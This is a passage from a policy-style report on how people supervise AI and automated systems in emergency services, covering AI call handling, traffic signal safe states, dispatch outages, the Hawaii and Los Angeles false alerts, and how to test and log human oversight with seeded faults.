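An early headline gave the impression that AI would answer the city's 911 calls in general. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the service, called the article "highly inaccurate" and said it had used the tool in this narrow way for two years, according to Poltorak's *911 gets an AI assist* (2026).

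The limits are well chosen because most misunderstandings result in the call going to a person. Someone who has a heart attack 150 metres from the crash says "no", or says nothing intelligible, and loses only the seconds the question took. The risk comes from callers who say "yes". A witness may have seen a child thrown clear of the car, assume the first caller mentioned it, and hang up. Two crashes can also happen within 200 metres of each other, and a caller may confirm the wrong one.

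The district says the tool has been a success, but Tyler's article gives no figures to support this. Staff could do a simple check by listening to a sample of the recorded "yes" calls and counting how many callers had information that the crews lacked.

### Wider limits in Snohomish and Kitsap

Ava, an AI agent from the company Aurelian, has much more freedom. It answers calls to Snohomish County's non-emergency line about things like noise and fireworks. It transfers callers to a dispatcher if it detects an emergency, and callers can ask for a person. KIRO 7 reports that Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, on a line where people used to wait 10 to 15 minutes.

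The county's 911 agency, SNO911, announced the launch in its *Important Notice* (2024), which called emergencies on that line "very rare". Ava then went live as a severe storm arrived. In the first 48 hours, the line received about 2,500 calls, and Ava transferred 149 of them, about one in 17, as possible emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One came from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors.

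The figure of 149 shows that Ava regularly has to recognise emergencies, although a storm isn't typical and many of the 149 may have turned out to be minor. Neither the agency nor the news reports appear to have published how many emergencies Ava failed to recognise. Dispatchers can't count them because they never hear the calls that Ava keeps. Even if staff listened to 3,000 randomly chosen calls and found no missed emergency, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 220 of the calls so far.

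Ava may well be safer than the old line, where an emergency caller could wait 15 minutes before anyone noticed. SNO911 also says the system has cut non-emergency calls reaching dispatchers by "up to 70% or more". The wording leaves the actual reduction unclear, but any large cut would free dispatchers for 911 calls.

Kitsap County started using Ava in May 2026. Bainbridge Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026) reports that the county had no separate non-emergency line before then, so every call went to 911. A resident who mistook a stroke for a minor complaint used to reach a dispatcher. If that resident now calls the new number, Ava has to recognise the stroke. Kitsap therefore has more reason than Snohomish to measure missed emergencies, and its results could differ even with the same software.

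### Language-model agents for traffic

Agents that control traffic are much further from real use. The Southwest Research Institute's agents worked with a live road traffic system but only looked up information and camera feeds. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, by Xue, Verma and colleagues, language models gave instructions to aircraft, but only in the BlueSky simulator.

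One group of agents translated a controller's spoken-style instructions into simulator commands with 71% accuracy, compared with 43% for a single model. Another agent, steering an aircraft around five others, reached its destination without a collision in 94.8% of 1,000 simulated flights. A much smaller conventional neural network succeeded in 96.1% and took less erratic routes.

The researchers intend to connect the two parts, which would compound the errors. If avoiding a collision took three commands and the translation errors were independent, all three would be correct only 36% of the time (0.71³). The models were small, and the one that steered the aircraft dates from 2019, so current models would probably do much better. The researchers present these agents as tools for simulation and training, not as replacements for controllers.

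The simulation left out much of what makes supervision hard. The aircraft moved in only two dimensions, a separate program detected the conflicts, and no controller had to notice a bad instruction and correct it in time. *Governing the Transition to Action* sets out ten requirements for AI that supports decisions in safety-critical work, including a record that people can audit, rules for when the AI may become active, and some account of the operator's state. It applies them to another simulated air traffic control system and finds that some of the requirements remain open research problems.

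## Overriding, stopping and reversing the system

Noticing an AI agent's mistake helps only if the supervisor can do something about it. Supervisors may have the power to reject a single output, stop the system, or undo what it has already done. A stop button only lets them stop the system. Pressing it doesn't bring back an ambulance that has gone to the wrong address, and a supervisor who presses it to reject one bad output also loses the good ones.

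| System | Reject one output | Stop the system | Undo what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Cancel a green light before it starts | Set the junction flashing | Impossible for cars already in the junction |
| Ambulance dispatch | Choose a different crew | Switch off the software and work by hand | Redirect the ambulance, though the lost minutes stay lost |
| Public warnings | Refuse to send the message | Cancel further transmission | Send a correction to the same phones |

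Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco blackout, but people still had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A quick demonstration of a stop button doesn't show what happens to operations already under way, so a buyer should also ask about those.

### How a junction stops itself

A traffic signal has a safe state, a condition it can be left in without causing harm. This is usually flashing lights, which mean that drivers should give way to one another or proceed with caution. A junction can enter this state without an operator because its roadside cabinet contains two separate devices. The controller is a small computer that sets which traffic gets a green light, and the conflict monitor checks the signals that result. If the monitor detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and sets all the signals flashing, according to MARC (2023), the regional planning council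 for the Kansas City area.

If a faulty switch keeps the north-south green lit while the controller turns on the east-west green, the controller may not detect the fault, because it has sent the right commands. The monitor can detect it because it measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps. Under the State of Connecticut's equipment specification, the monitor must trigger once two conflicting signals have been on together for 450 milliseconds. It must ignore overlaps of less than 200 milliseconds, presumably so that electrical flickers don't keep stopping the junction. It also triggers if one direction has had no light for more than a second.

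The monitor then switches the lamps to flashing, and they flash until somebody resets the monitor. Turning the power off and on doesn't clear a conflict, and a reset holds only if the fault has gone. A car at 50 km/h travels about six metres in 450 milliseconds. The operator in the time-budget example needed 20 times as long, nine seconds, to deal with a single signal change.

Wires soldered to a removable card determine which greens the Connecticut monitor allows together, so a software update to an AI controller can't change them. In California, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal to have an independent flasher, a manual switch and a conflict monitor. The lights must keep flashing even if somebody switches off or removes the controller. These requirements also apply to San Anselmo's AI-controlled signals.

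Stopping a junction by switching its signals to flashing carries some risk, because a green can turn to flashing red without warning. A scheduled change must show drivers a yellow light before a red one, but the monitor and the manual switch can start the flashing at any moment. That risk is worth taking to end a conflict between two greens, but not to clear a slow queue. To restart signals that have been flashing red in all directions, California recommends at least six seconds of steady red before the main road gets a green.

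Authorities differ on which colours to flash. California's guidance allows yellow on the main road and red on the others, while the Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends red in every direction after a malfunction. All-red flashing delays more drivers but makes everyone stop. With mixed colours, a driver at a flashing red may wrongly expect the cross traffic to stop as well. Pedestrians get no walk signal in either case.

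A city can switch off its AI without setting the lights to flash. Signal controllers typically store a schedule of ordinary timing plans, and the junction could go back to one of those. The city should find out which kind of stop its operators' button triggers, because setting 200 junctions flashing at rush hour would cause a lot of disruption that fixed timings would avoid.

The conflict monitor guards against a narrow set of faults. It does not respond to a green that is too short for a slow pedestrian to cross, or to a side road that waits ten minutes, because no two greens conflict. Jefferson County, Colorado (2021) warns that strong winds or a crash can turn a signal head so that the wrong drivers see its green light. The monitor does not respond to this either, because the voltages are still correct. An operator with a camera might notice a turned signal head, so watching for one is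 a better use of their attention than watching for conflicting greens, which the monitor already detects.

According to FHWA, the federal highway agency, some American highway agencies accept a person in place of the monitor for temporary signals that a worker operates by hand at the roadside. That worker watches one site and controls its signals directly, so this exception does not support relying on an operator who watches a whole district from a desk.

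### Why dispatch centres have no safe state

A dispatch centre that switches off its call-ranking software has no fallback equivalent to a traffic signal's flashing lights. People keep ringing for help, so staff must immediately start working by hand. Two recent outages of ordinary dispatch software show how much can be lost in the change to manual work.

On the night of 16 November 2026, Vermont officials learned of a security threat to Valcour, a system that police use to track incidents from the first call until the case is closed, and they took it offline the next morning. Valcour handles dispatch and records for nearly all the state's law enforcement and supports many fire and ambulance services, according to Putman (2026) in *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident*. Solsaa (2026) reports in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during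 cyberthreat-related outage* that more than two weeks later, police were still using older back-up systems and some were writing on paper.

Jeremy Evans, the police chief in Brattleboro, told Solsaa that the outage had not slowed responses but that officers knew less about the calls they were going to. That can be dangerous if, for example, nobody can tell them about an earlier violent incident at the address. Evans was describing one town, so an investigation should compare response times across the state before and after 17 November. It should also look for harm that response times don't show, such as cases where a crew arrived promptly but without the information it needed.

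Vermont could stop using Valcour overnight, but replacing it will take much longer. Officials hope to have an interim system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January, which would mean at least six weeks of makeshift work. They are considering returning to the system that Valcour replaced.

In October 2026, dispatch software in Oakland, California, froze with an error message, and the centre's phone lines and internet connection also failed, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). Harris (2026), in *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down*, reports that the police temporarily moved their 911 work to the county sheriff's office. Because working with pen and paper is little use if calls don't arrive, Oakland needed a second centre with its own connections. A plan that covered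 only software failure would not have been enough.

### What manual work requires

Dispatchers who take over from the software need to know which callers are waiting and where the ambulances are. If that information exists only in the software, they lose it when the software stops. The system could copy a list of open incidents and crew positions to a separate computer every minute, and print it if that computer might fail too. The list should include the original call descriptions as well as the AI's rankings, since the centre may have stopped the software because the rankings were wrong.

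Working by hand also takes more people. Suppose ten dispatchers receive four calls a minute, and each call takes two minutes with software and three without. With software they can handle five calls a minute and are busy 80% of the time. By hand they can handle only 3.3, so the backlog grows by 40 calls an hour. Twelve dispatchers would only just keep up, and 15 would restore the original spare capacity. A centre that cut its staff because the software saved time would have to find the extra dispatchers during the outage. Oakland's solution is also limited by staffing, since a neighbouring centre has its own callers to answer.

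Bainbridge expected manual skills to fade without use, but there is little direct evidence on dispatchers, so it is unclear how long they can go without ranking calls by hand before getting noticeably worse at it.

A centre can lose the skill of working without the software even if no individual forgets it. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of those who once worked without the software will still be there after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and their replacements will have learned on the software. An old back-up system will likewise be new to anyone hired since the centre stopped using it. Regular manual shifts on quiet nights would maintain the skill and show whether the printed list contains what people need.

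Those shifts should include switching back to the software. If dispatchers have sent six ambulances by hand and the system restarts with its old data, it may recommend crews that are already with patients. Somebody has to enter the paper records first, while others keep answering calls.

### Hawaii's missile alert

Public warnings show most clearly why stopping a system and undoing its effects are separate powers. On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

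A supervisor started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained "this is not a drill". One officer, who later wrote that they had heard only the second phrase, picked the live alert from a menu that also listed tests. The software asked whether they were sure, without showing the alert message again, and the officer clicked "yes". It asked the same question before tests.

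The prompt let the officer reject the alert, but it could do little to stop someone who believed the threat was real. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty had made the mistake. Once the alert was sent, phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds. The alerting systems do not let them question a message.

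| Time | What the agency did | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | Sent the false alert | 0 |
| 8:09 | Told the governor that it was false | 2 |
| 8:12 | Cancelled further transmission | 5 |
| 8:20 | Posted on social media that there was no missile | 13 |
| 8:27 | Met to discuss sending a correction | 20 |
| 8:31 | Began preparing the correction | 24 |
| 8:45 | Sent the correction to phones and broadcasters | 38 |

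The cancellation at 8:12 worked as designed. It stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but it didn't recall messages already on people's screens or send an all-clear. Meanwhile, so many people rang the agency that some calls failed to get through. The governor could not share the agency's social media post until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password.

The correction went out 33 minutes after the cancellation. Staff spent 15 of those minutes contacting officials and broadcasters and posting online, four agreeing how to send a correction, and 14 preparing and issuing it. The agency had never expected to send a false alert, so it had no procedure or template for correcting one. With a ready message and permission to use it, staff could have sent the correction at about the same time as the cancellation. Even if they had spent five more minutes checking, people would have waited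 about ten minutes instead of 38.

The agency had refined its drill checklist over months, but according to McGinnis the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The drills had therefore prepared staff to send a warning but not to withdraw one. Hawaii has since written a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test.

Other governments may not have learned from this. In 2020, Ontario mistakenly warned residents of an incident at a nuclear power plant and took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

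### The Los Angeles evacuation warning

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. The outline of the evacuation area never reached the federal alerting system, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). The software, from Genasys, didn't warn staff that the outline was missing. Genasys blames a network disruption but could not reproduce the error, so the cause is unconfirmed.

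Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that nothing had looked wrong on the screen until the public received the alert. Staff could have rejected the alert but had no reason to. Genasys has since made the software warn users when an alert is about to go to the whole county, which gives them a reason to reject it.

The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. KEYT puts the gap between the original alert and the correction at about 22 minutes, which fits if the 20 minutes ran from the cancellation. Los Angeles therefore corrected its alert about 15 minutes faster than Hawaii. In both places, nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after staff had cancelled the alert, so a faster stop button would have done little to shorten it.

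The correction was also harder to write because the Los Angeles warning was correct for people near the fire, whereas Hawaii could withdraw its whole message. The original warning was "for your area" and did not name the fire or the neighbourhoods. The follow-up told people to disregard the "last" evacuation warning, which it said was for the Kenneth Fire only. Several fires were burning and the county had sent dozens of alerts that month, so the last warning on somebody's phone could have been a genuine one about another fire. A correction template should have blanks for the time and place of the message it withdraws, and should say who still has to leave.

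In the days after the cancellation, some phones kept receiving old warnings although none were active. A county official wrote that all efforts to control the error had so far failed, according to 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*. Federal officials first thought that phone equipment had stored the messages when it lost power and sent them when the power came back. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later attributed delayed and duplicate alerts instead to technical problems such as network overload, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. The county doesn't control the phone networks, but it has since added a date and time to its message templates so that people can recognise an old warning.

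As a fallback, California's emergency services office sent alerts on the county's behalf from 10 January, while county staff still chose the area and drafted the text. The county went back to Genasys on 30 January, after the company had added and tested safeguards.

### Permission to intervene

Hawaii's staff had the equipment to send a correction, but they believed they had to contact FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before using it, according to ABC7. They reached FEMA only at 8:30, on the second attempt, and settled the question in a 45-second call. A written rule could have settled it before the alert went out.

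The simplest such rule would let anyone who can send a warning also correct it without asking a manager. But somebody could withdraw a genuine warning by mistake, which could be worse than a false alarm, so a second officer should confirm the correction, as with the warning itself. In Hawaii that would have taken very little time, since other officers in the room already knew that the missile was part of an exercise.

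Staff who are allowed to override a system may still not do so if they expect to be punished for it. ProPublica reports that American emergency managers have lost their jobs after warning of disasters that didn't materialise, and that some officials are reluctant to send alerts. Dispatchers who override an AI are in a similar position, because a bad override is visibly their own decision, whereas they can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. Seattle's fire department doesn't penalise staff for ignoring its prompts, which removes one reason to follow them blindly. Services should also judge overrides by what the dispatcher knew at the time, because even good decisions sometimes end badly.

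### Who takes the blame

Hawaii officials first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button (Global News, 2018). The FCC's investigation found many more causes, including a confusing recording, an unsupervised drill, a menu that mixed tests with live alerts, and no check by a second person. The officer who sent the alert lost their job. Two higher-ranking officials resigned and another was suspended, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

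The officer bore some of the blame, since colleagues heard the same recording and understood it. But dismissing the officer would not have stopped the next person from making the same mistake with the same menu. Blaming the person who sent the Los Angeles warning would have made even less sense, because nothing on their screen showed the error.

Before blaming a supervisor, an inquiry should establish which of the three powers (overriding, stopping or reversing the system) that person had. Suppose an AI sends an ambulance to the wrong street and the dispatcher notices a minute later. If the dispatcher could have redirected the crew but forgot to, the dispatcher is partly at fault. If only a shift manager could redirect crews, and the manager was on a lunch break, the responsibility lies with whoever wrote that rule and didn't arrange cover.

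Fear of blame can also make the cause harder to find. The Hawaii officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley doesn't say why. Investigators therefore could not fully judge whether the officer had believed the missile was real or had sent the live alert by accident. That matters because a clearer menu would help prevent a wrong selection, but not an alert that the officer meant to send.

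## Testing whether the supervision works

Testing whether the person on duty will notice an error and correct it in time requires presenting them with one. An audit of training records and controls can only confirm that safeguards exist. Hawaii's emergency agency would probably have passed such an audit before its false missile alert, because it had drills, a confirmation prompt and a working cancel function.

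*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that checklist items such as "staff have received training" are easy to verify but can be met even when supervision doesn't work. An experiment measures whether supervision is effective, but it needs people who can design studies, and its results may not apply to other control rooms. The paper suggests adding an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. Emergency services should use the checklist to find gaps they can fix first, such as a missing override, and then run the experiment in every case, because a clear checklist result can still be wrong.

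### Running the test

The service first lists the errors that could hurt someone and that a supervisor could correct. For call-ranking software, these might include a heart attack ranked as minor, an ambulance sent to the wrong address and a call that disappears from the queue. The missing call produces no alert, so it tests whether anyone is looking. For each error, the service uses the time budget to set a time limit and decides what share supervisors must catch. It has to do this before the test because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

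Next, the organization running the test plants the errors among ordinary cases, at a rate as close to the real one as is practical. A team that overrides everything would catch every planted error, so the test also has to measure how often supervisors interfere with correct output. Most cases should therefore contain no errors.

Some of the faults used in the test should be mistakes the system has actually made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing how often a checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. Suppose dispatchers miss 10% of invented faults but 25% of the software's real mistakes, a ratio of 2.5. If the software makes 20 mistakes, dispatchers would miss five, but a test using only invented faults would predict two. Ghanem reports no experiment with this measure, but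 the concern is realistic for dispatch, since the Copenhagen dispatchers and their software tended to miss the same patients.

During the test, observers record whether the supervisor noticed each fault, what the supervisor did, and how long passed before the correction took effect. They also record every intervention when there was no fault. Noticing and correcting need separate entries because a dispatcher who spots a wrong address but can't redirect the crew needs a different remedy from one who never looked.

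Finally, the service compares how the system alone, people alone, and both together perform on similar cases. In a test with 200 recorded calls for each, the software alone might make 10 serious errors, dispatchers alone 24, and dispatchers with the software 14. The dispatchers would then have made the software's results worse, but a service that compared only the last two figures would announce a success.

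Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. Ambulance dispatch should aim for the third level, but a signal operator can't time lights better than the automatic controller and may only need to reach the first. A test of that operator should include a sudden failure and measure how well they run the junctions afterwards.

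Testing the system alone doesn't show how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without people differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A control room that bought the first would need about a third more reviewing time than one that bought the second.

### Adding up benefit and harm

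The earlier comparison of approval and veto left out wrongful interventions, in which a supervisor overrides a correct decision. The net benefit of supervision per 1,000 decisions is

*B* = *ca* − *wk* − 1,000*t*,

where *c* is the number of errors that supervisors correct, *a* the harm each correction avoids, *w* the number of wrongful interventions, *k* the harm each one causes, and *t* the average harm from delay per decision. All the harms must be in the same unit, such as minutes of waiting.

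Suppose ambulance software gets five assignments in 1,000 wrong. Dispatchers catch four of the five, and each catch saves a patient ten minutes, for a total of 40 minutes. They also override 1% of the correct assignments, about ten, and each of those overrides delays a patient by five minutes, for a total of about 50 minutes. Approving an assignment takes three seconds, which adds up to 50 minutes over 1,000 decisions.

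| Minutes per 1,000 decisions | Approval | Veto without delay | Veto with half as many wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by correct interventions | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Lost to wrongful interventions | −50 | −50 | −25 |
| Lost to delay | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit | −60 | −10 | +15 |

The dispatchers in this example are good at their job, but correct assignments outnumber wrong ones 995 to five. They override only 1% of the correct ones, yet those make up ten of their 14 overrides. A similar imbalance led the software in Copenhagen to raise false cardiac arrest alerts. Requiring the dispatchers' approval would help only if the software got more than about 12 assignments in 1,000 wrong. Supervision that used to help can therefore start to do harm as software improves, even if the supervisors perform as well as before. In the Swedish trial, too, staff would have chosen better overall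 by always following the advice.

A negative result is a reason to redesign the supervision, but not necessarily to remove it. The table shows two ways to improve it. The result also depends heavily on rare, serious errors. If one of the four caught mistakes would have delayed a patient by two hours instead of ten minutes, the time saved rises from 40 minutes to 150, and even the approval arrangement saves 50 minutes overall. A test that includes only small errors can therefore make useful supervision look harmful. A service that gives urgent minutes more weight should publish the weights it chose.

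### How many faults are enough

A supervisor who catches every fault in a short test may still miss many in service. If the true miss rate is *p* and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the supervisor catches all *n* faults, the miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't prove there is no risk.

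| Faults caught without a miss | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss changes the assessment less than managers may think, because a test with no misses doesn't prove that the supervision is perfect. With three misses in 60, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be about 12%.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages, but the numbers quickly become small. If the 60 faults consist of ten each of six kinds, catching all ten of one kind still leaves a possible miss rate of up to 26% for that kind (by the exact formula, since ten is too few for the shortcut). A service should therefore concentrate its test on the two or three most dangerous errors. It should also spread the faults over many supervisors and shifts,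 because the best operator's results on a weekday morning are little evidence of how others perform at night.

### Tests that flatter

Testing supervisors at a realistic fault rate makes it hard to collect a large sample. If a city's signal controller has four dangerous faults a year, collecting 60 would take 15 years, so every practical test has to present faults more often than they occur in real life. This makes the test overstate how well supervisors detect faults, because people find things more easily when they expect them.

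Making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't prevent the effect, which also appears in radiologists and airport security officers. It may be weaker in control rooms, because operators often never learn what they missed, and in one road hazard experiment the effect emerged only when researchers told participants how they had done. Still, the catch rate from a one-hour exercise with ten faults is best treated as an upper limit on the rate in real work, where faults are rarer.

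Announcing the test in advance also makes the results look better than everyday performance. The supervisors will come rested, and their manager will have someone else answer the phone. People also search better when they are observed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming participants improved their detection overall, though targets still became harder to find as they got rarer. Staff should know that the service seeds faults, because secret tests would damage trust, but not when it will do so.

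A permanent programme of occasional planted faults is better than an annual test. With 12 operators and one planted fault each per fortnight, a control room would collect 60 results in ten weeks. Operators would still face planted faults far more often than real ones. To estimate how much this inflates the catch rate, the service could give half the operators a planted fault every two months instead and compare the two groups.

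Seeding can also improve the performance it measures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In some sessions they added displays that contained a T, raising the overall share to as much as 25%, and gave feedback after each added display. Students then found more of the Ts in the regular displays, and false alarms stayed rare. An earlier method that used bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, so a service should keep counting wrongful interventions.

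The benefit was limited to what the students had practised on. When they had to look for both a T and an O, extra displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them more often. An operator who regularly gets seeded detector failures may therefore get better at spotting failed detectors but not at noticing a signal head that the wind has turned. The service needs a varied set of faults and should replace them regularly so that staff don't learn to recognise them. If it stops seeding faults after the inspection, the measured catch rate no longer shows how well the control room detects them.

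### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded faults in daily security work for years. Software inserts guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners that the threat was fictional as soon as they respond. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined how convincing the images are. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. The researchers asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the images, and about 34% looked unrealistic after adjustment for the sampling. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top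 of a small purse. The share that looked unrealistic was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag.

If screeners caught every unrealistic picture because it looked odd, they would miss about 18% of the realistic ones instead of 12%. That is the extreme case, and the study didn't establish how many pictures they caught for that reason. A dispatch centre could easily make the same mistake by staging test calls with actors who sound as if they are acting. Altering recordings of real calls would be safer.

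Seeding faults during live operation is riskier on the road than at an airport, where the worst result is usually a bag search. AESIA would keep deliberate errors in test environments for this reason. A traffic authority can reduce the risk by changing only what the operator sees. For example, the operator's map might show a frozen detector while the controller still receives correct data. The software would reveal the test as soon as the operator responded or the time limit ran out, and cancel it if a real incident began. Dispatch centres should use recorded calls in a simulator, since even a brief false emergency diverts attention from real callers.

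*Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a harsher exercise. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation gives them deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. In a dispatch exercise, the software could display a confident but false reason for its choice after a dispatcher correctly overrides it. This would show whether dispatchers stand by a good decision, which testing only their ability to spot errors can't show.

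### Air traffic control agents take a trainee's exam

The most thorough recent assessment in a neighbouring field tested AI agents instead of their supervisors. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) put two agents through an adapted version of the exam that NATS, a British air traffic control provider, gives trainees on a five-month basic course. The course content follows UK regulations.

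Each agent controlled simulated aircraft in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor from the training college watched each run, graded several competencies on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, so efficient routes couldn't make up for poor safety.

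Hawk followed rules that its developers had drawn from expert interviews, and Falcon searched mathematically for the best routes. Neither agent used a language model.

| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
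| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments record no case of aircraft coming too close together. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction.

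That strictness makes sense statistically. Even if aircraft stay far enough apart in three exercises, they could still get too close in as many as 63% of exercises overall. Outcomes from 90 minutes of work are very weak evidence, but an expert who watches how the work is done can find several faults in that time.

The grades depend on human judgement, so the researchers also checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well above chance, and it was similar for agents and trainees. This is enough to identify clear failures, but a single instructor's grade on a borderline run would be unreliable.

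The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is the examiner. Nobody had to supervise an agent, notice a bad instruction and correct it, so the study did not test oversight. The assessment also left out radio communication and human factors. It covered only basic training in fictional airspace, with coordination between sectors largely fixed in advance.

A road or dispatch authority could still use much of the method. It could hold software to the standard it already has for its own staff, using hidden exercises, written reasons and a separate pass mark for safety. For traffic signals, examiners could ask whether each action leaves the junction safe if the operator does nothing more. The authority should check whether its examiners agree with one another before relying on them, and repeat the exam after every major software update.

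The missing test of supervisors would need little new equipment. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulator, which lets controllers watch an agent's run, step in and replay it. The August version of Hawk would suit this test well because it is good enough for people to start trusting it but still makes known safety mistakes.

### What to log in service

Tests are occasional, but logs cover every shift. Four measures are worth recording, though each is hard to interpret without a comparison.

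| Measure | Compare it with | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The system's measured error rate | Far fewer overrides than errors, or large differences between people doing similar work |
| Outcome after override | What would probably have happened otherwise, and a sample of accepted decisions | Overrides that are wrong more often than right |
| Response time | The time a proper check takes, and the time budget | Many answers too quick to involve a check, or slow ones late in a shift |
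| Unanswered alerts | All alerts, by hour and workload | Clusters when the supervisor has other work |

Outcomes are the hardest data to collect. A service that follows up only on overridden decisions will find cases where supervisors were wrong to intervene, but it will miss the system's errors that they accepted. It therefore also needs to follow up on a random sample of accepted decisions. Reviewers should judge both kinds of case without knowing whether the supervisor or the system made the final decision.

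The log should record each response time individually, because an average would hide both reflexive clicks and slow responses. It should also record alerts that clear by themselves, since it's possible that nobody saw them.

The ICO wants organisations to record the reason for each override. Having to write a justification can discourage overrides, so a dispatch centre could offer a short on-screen list of reasons and also ask for a reason when staff accept some decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests also tracking near misses, how often reviewers refer cases upwards, and whether they were able to change outcomes. It warns of "fictional human oversight", in which people appear to have control but don't. A log full of overrides that came too late to affect the outcome would be an example.

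A very low override rate is the most ambiguous figure, because a good system gives operators few errors to correct. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it, but with a good system it can take many months of records to support that conclusion. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and an operator sees 500 a month, there is a 61% chance that a given month contains no errors. Over a year the chance falls to about one in 400, so a complete absence of overrides is a strong warning that the operator isn't reviewing the decisions.

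Seeded faults can quickly show whether a low override rate reflects a good system or an inattentive supervisor. For example, two control rooms might each handle 10,000 decisions a month and make 50 correct overrides, a rate of 0.5%. Over several months, supervisors in the first room catch 54 of 60 seeded faults (90%), while those in the second catch 12 of 60 (20%). If they catch real errors at the same rates, the first room has about 56 errors a month and misses six, while the second has about 250 and misses 200.

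The override logs of the two rooms look identical, but the second room has a worse system as well as worse supervision. Its managers should first limit what the system may do, because 200 errors a month would go uncorrected while staff were being trained. If real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones, both rooms have more real errors than estimated.
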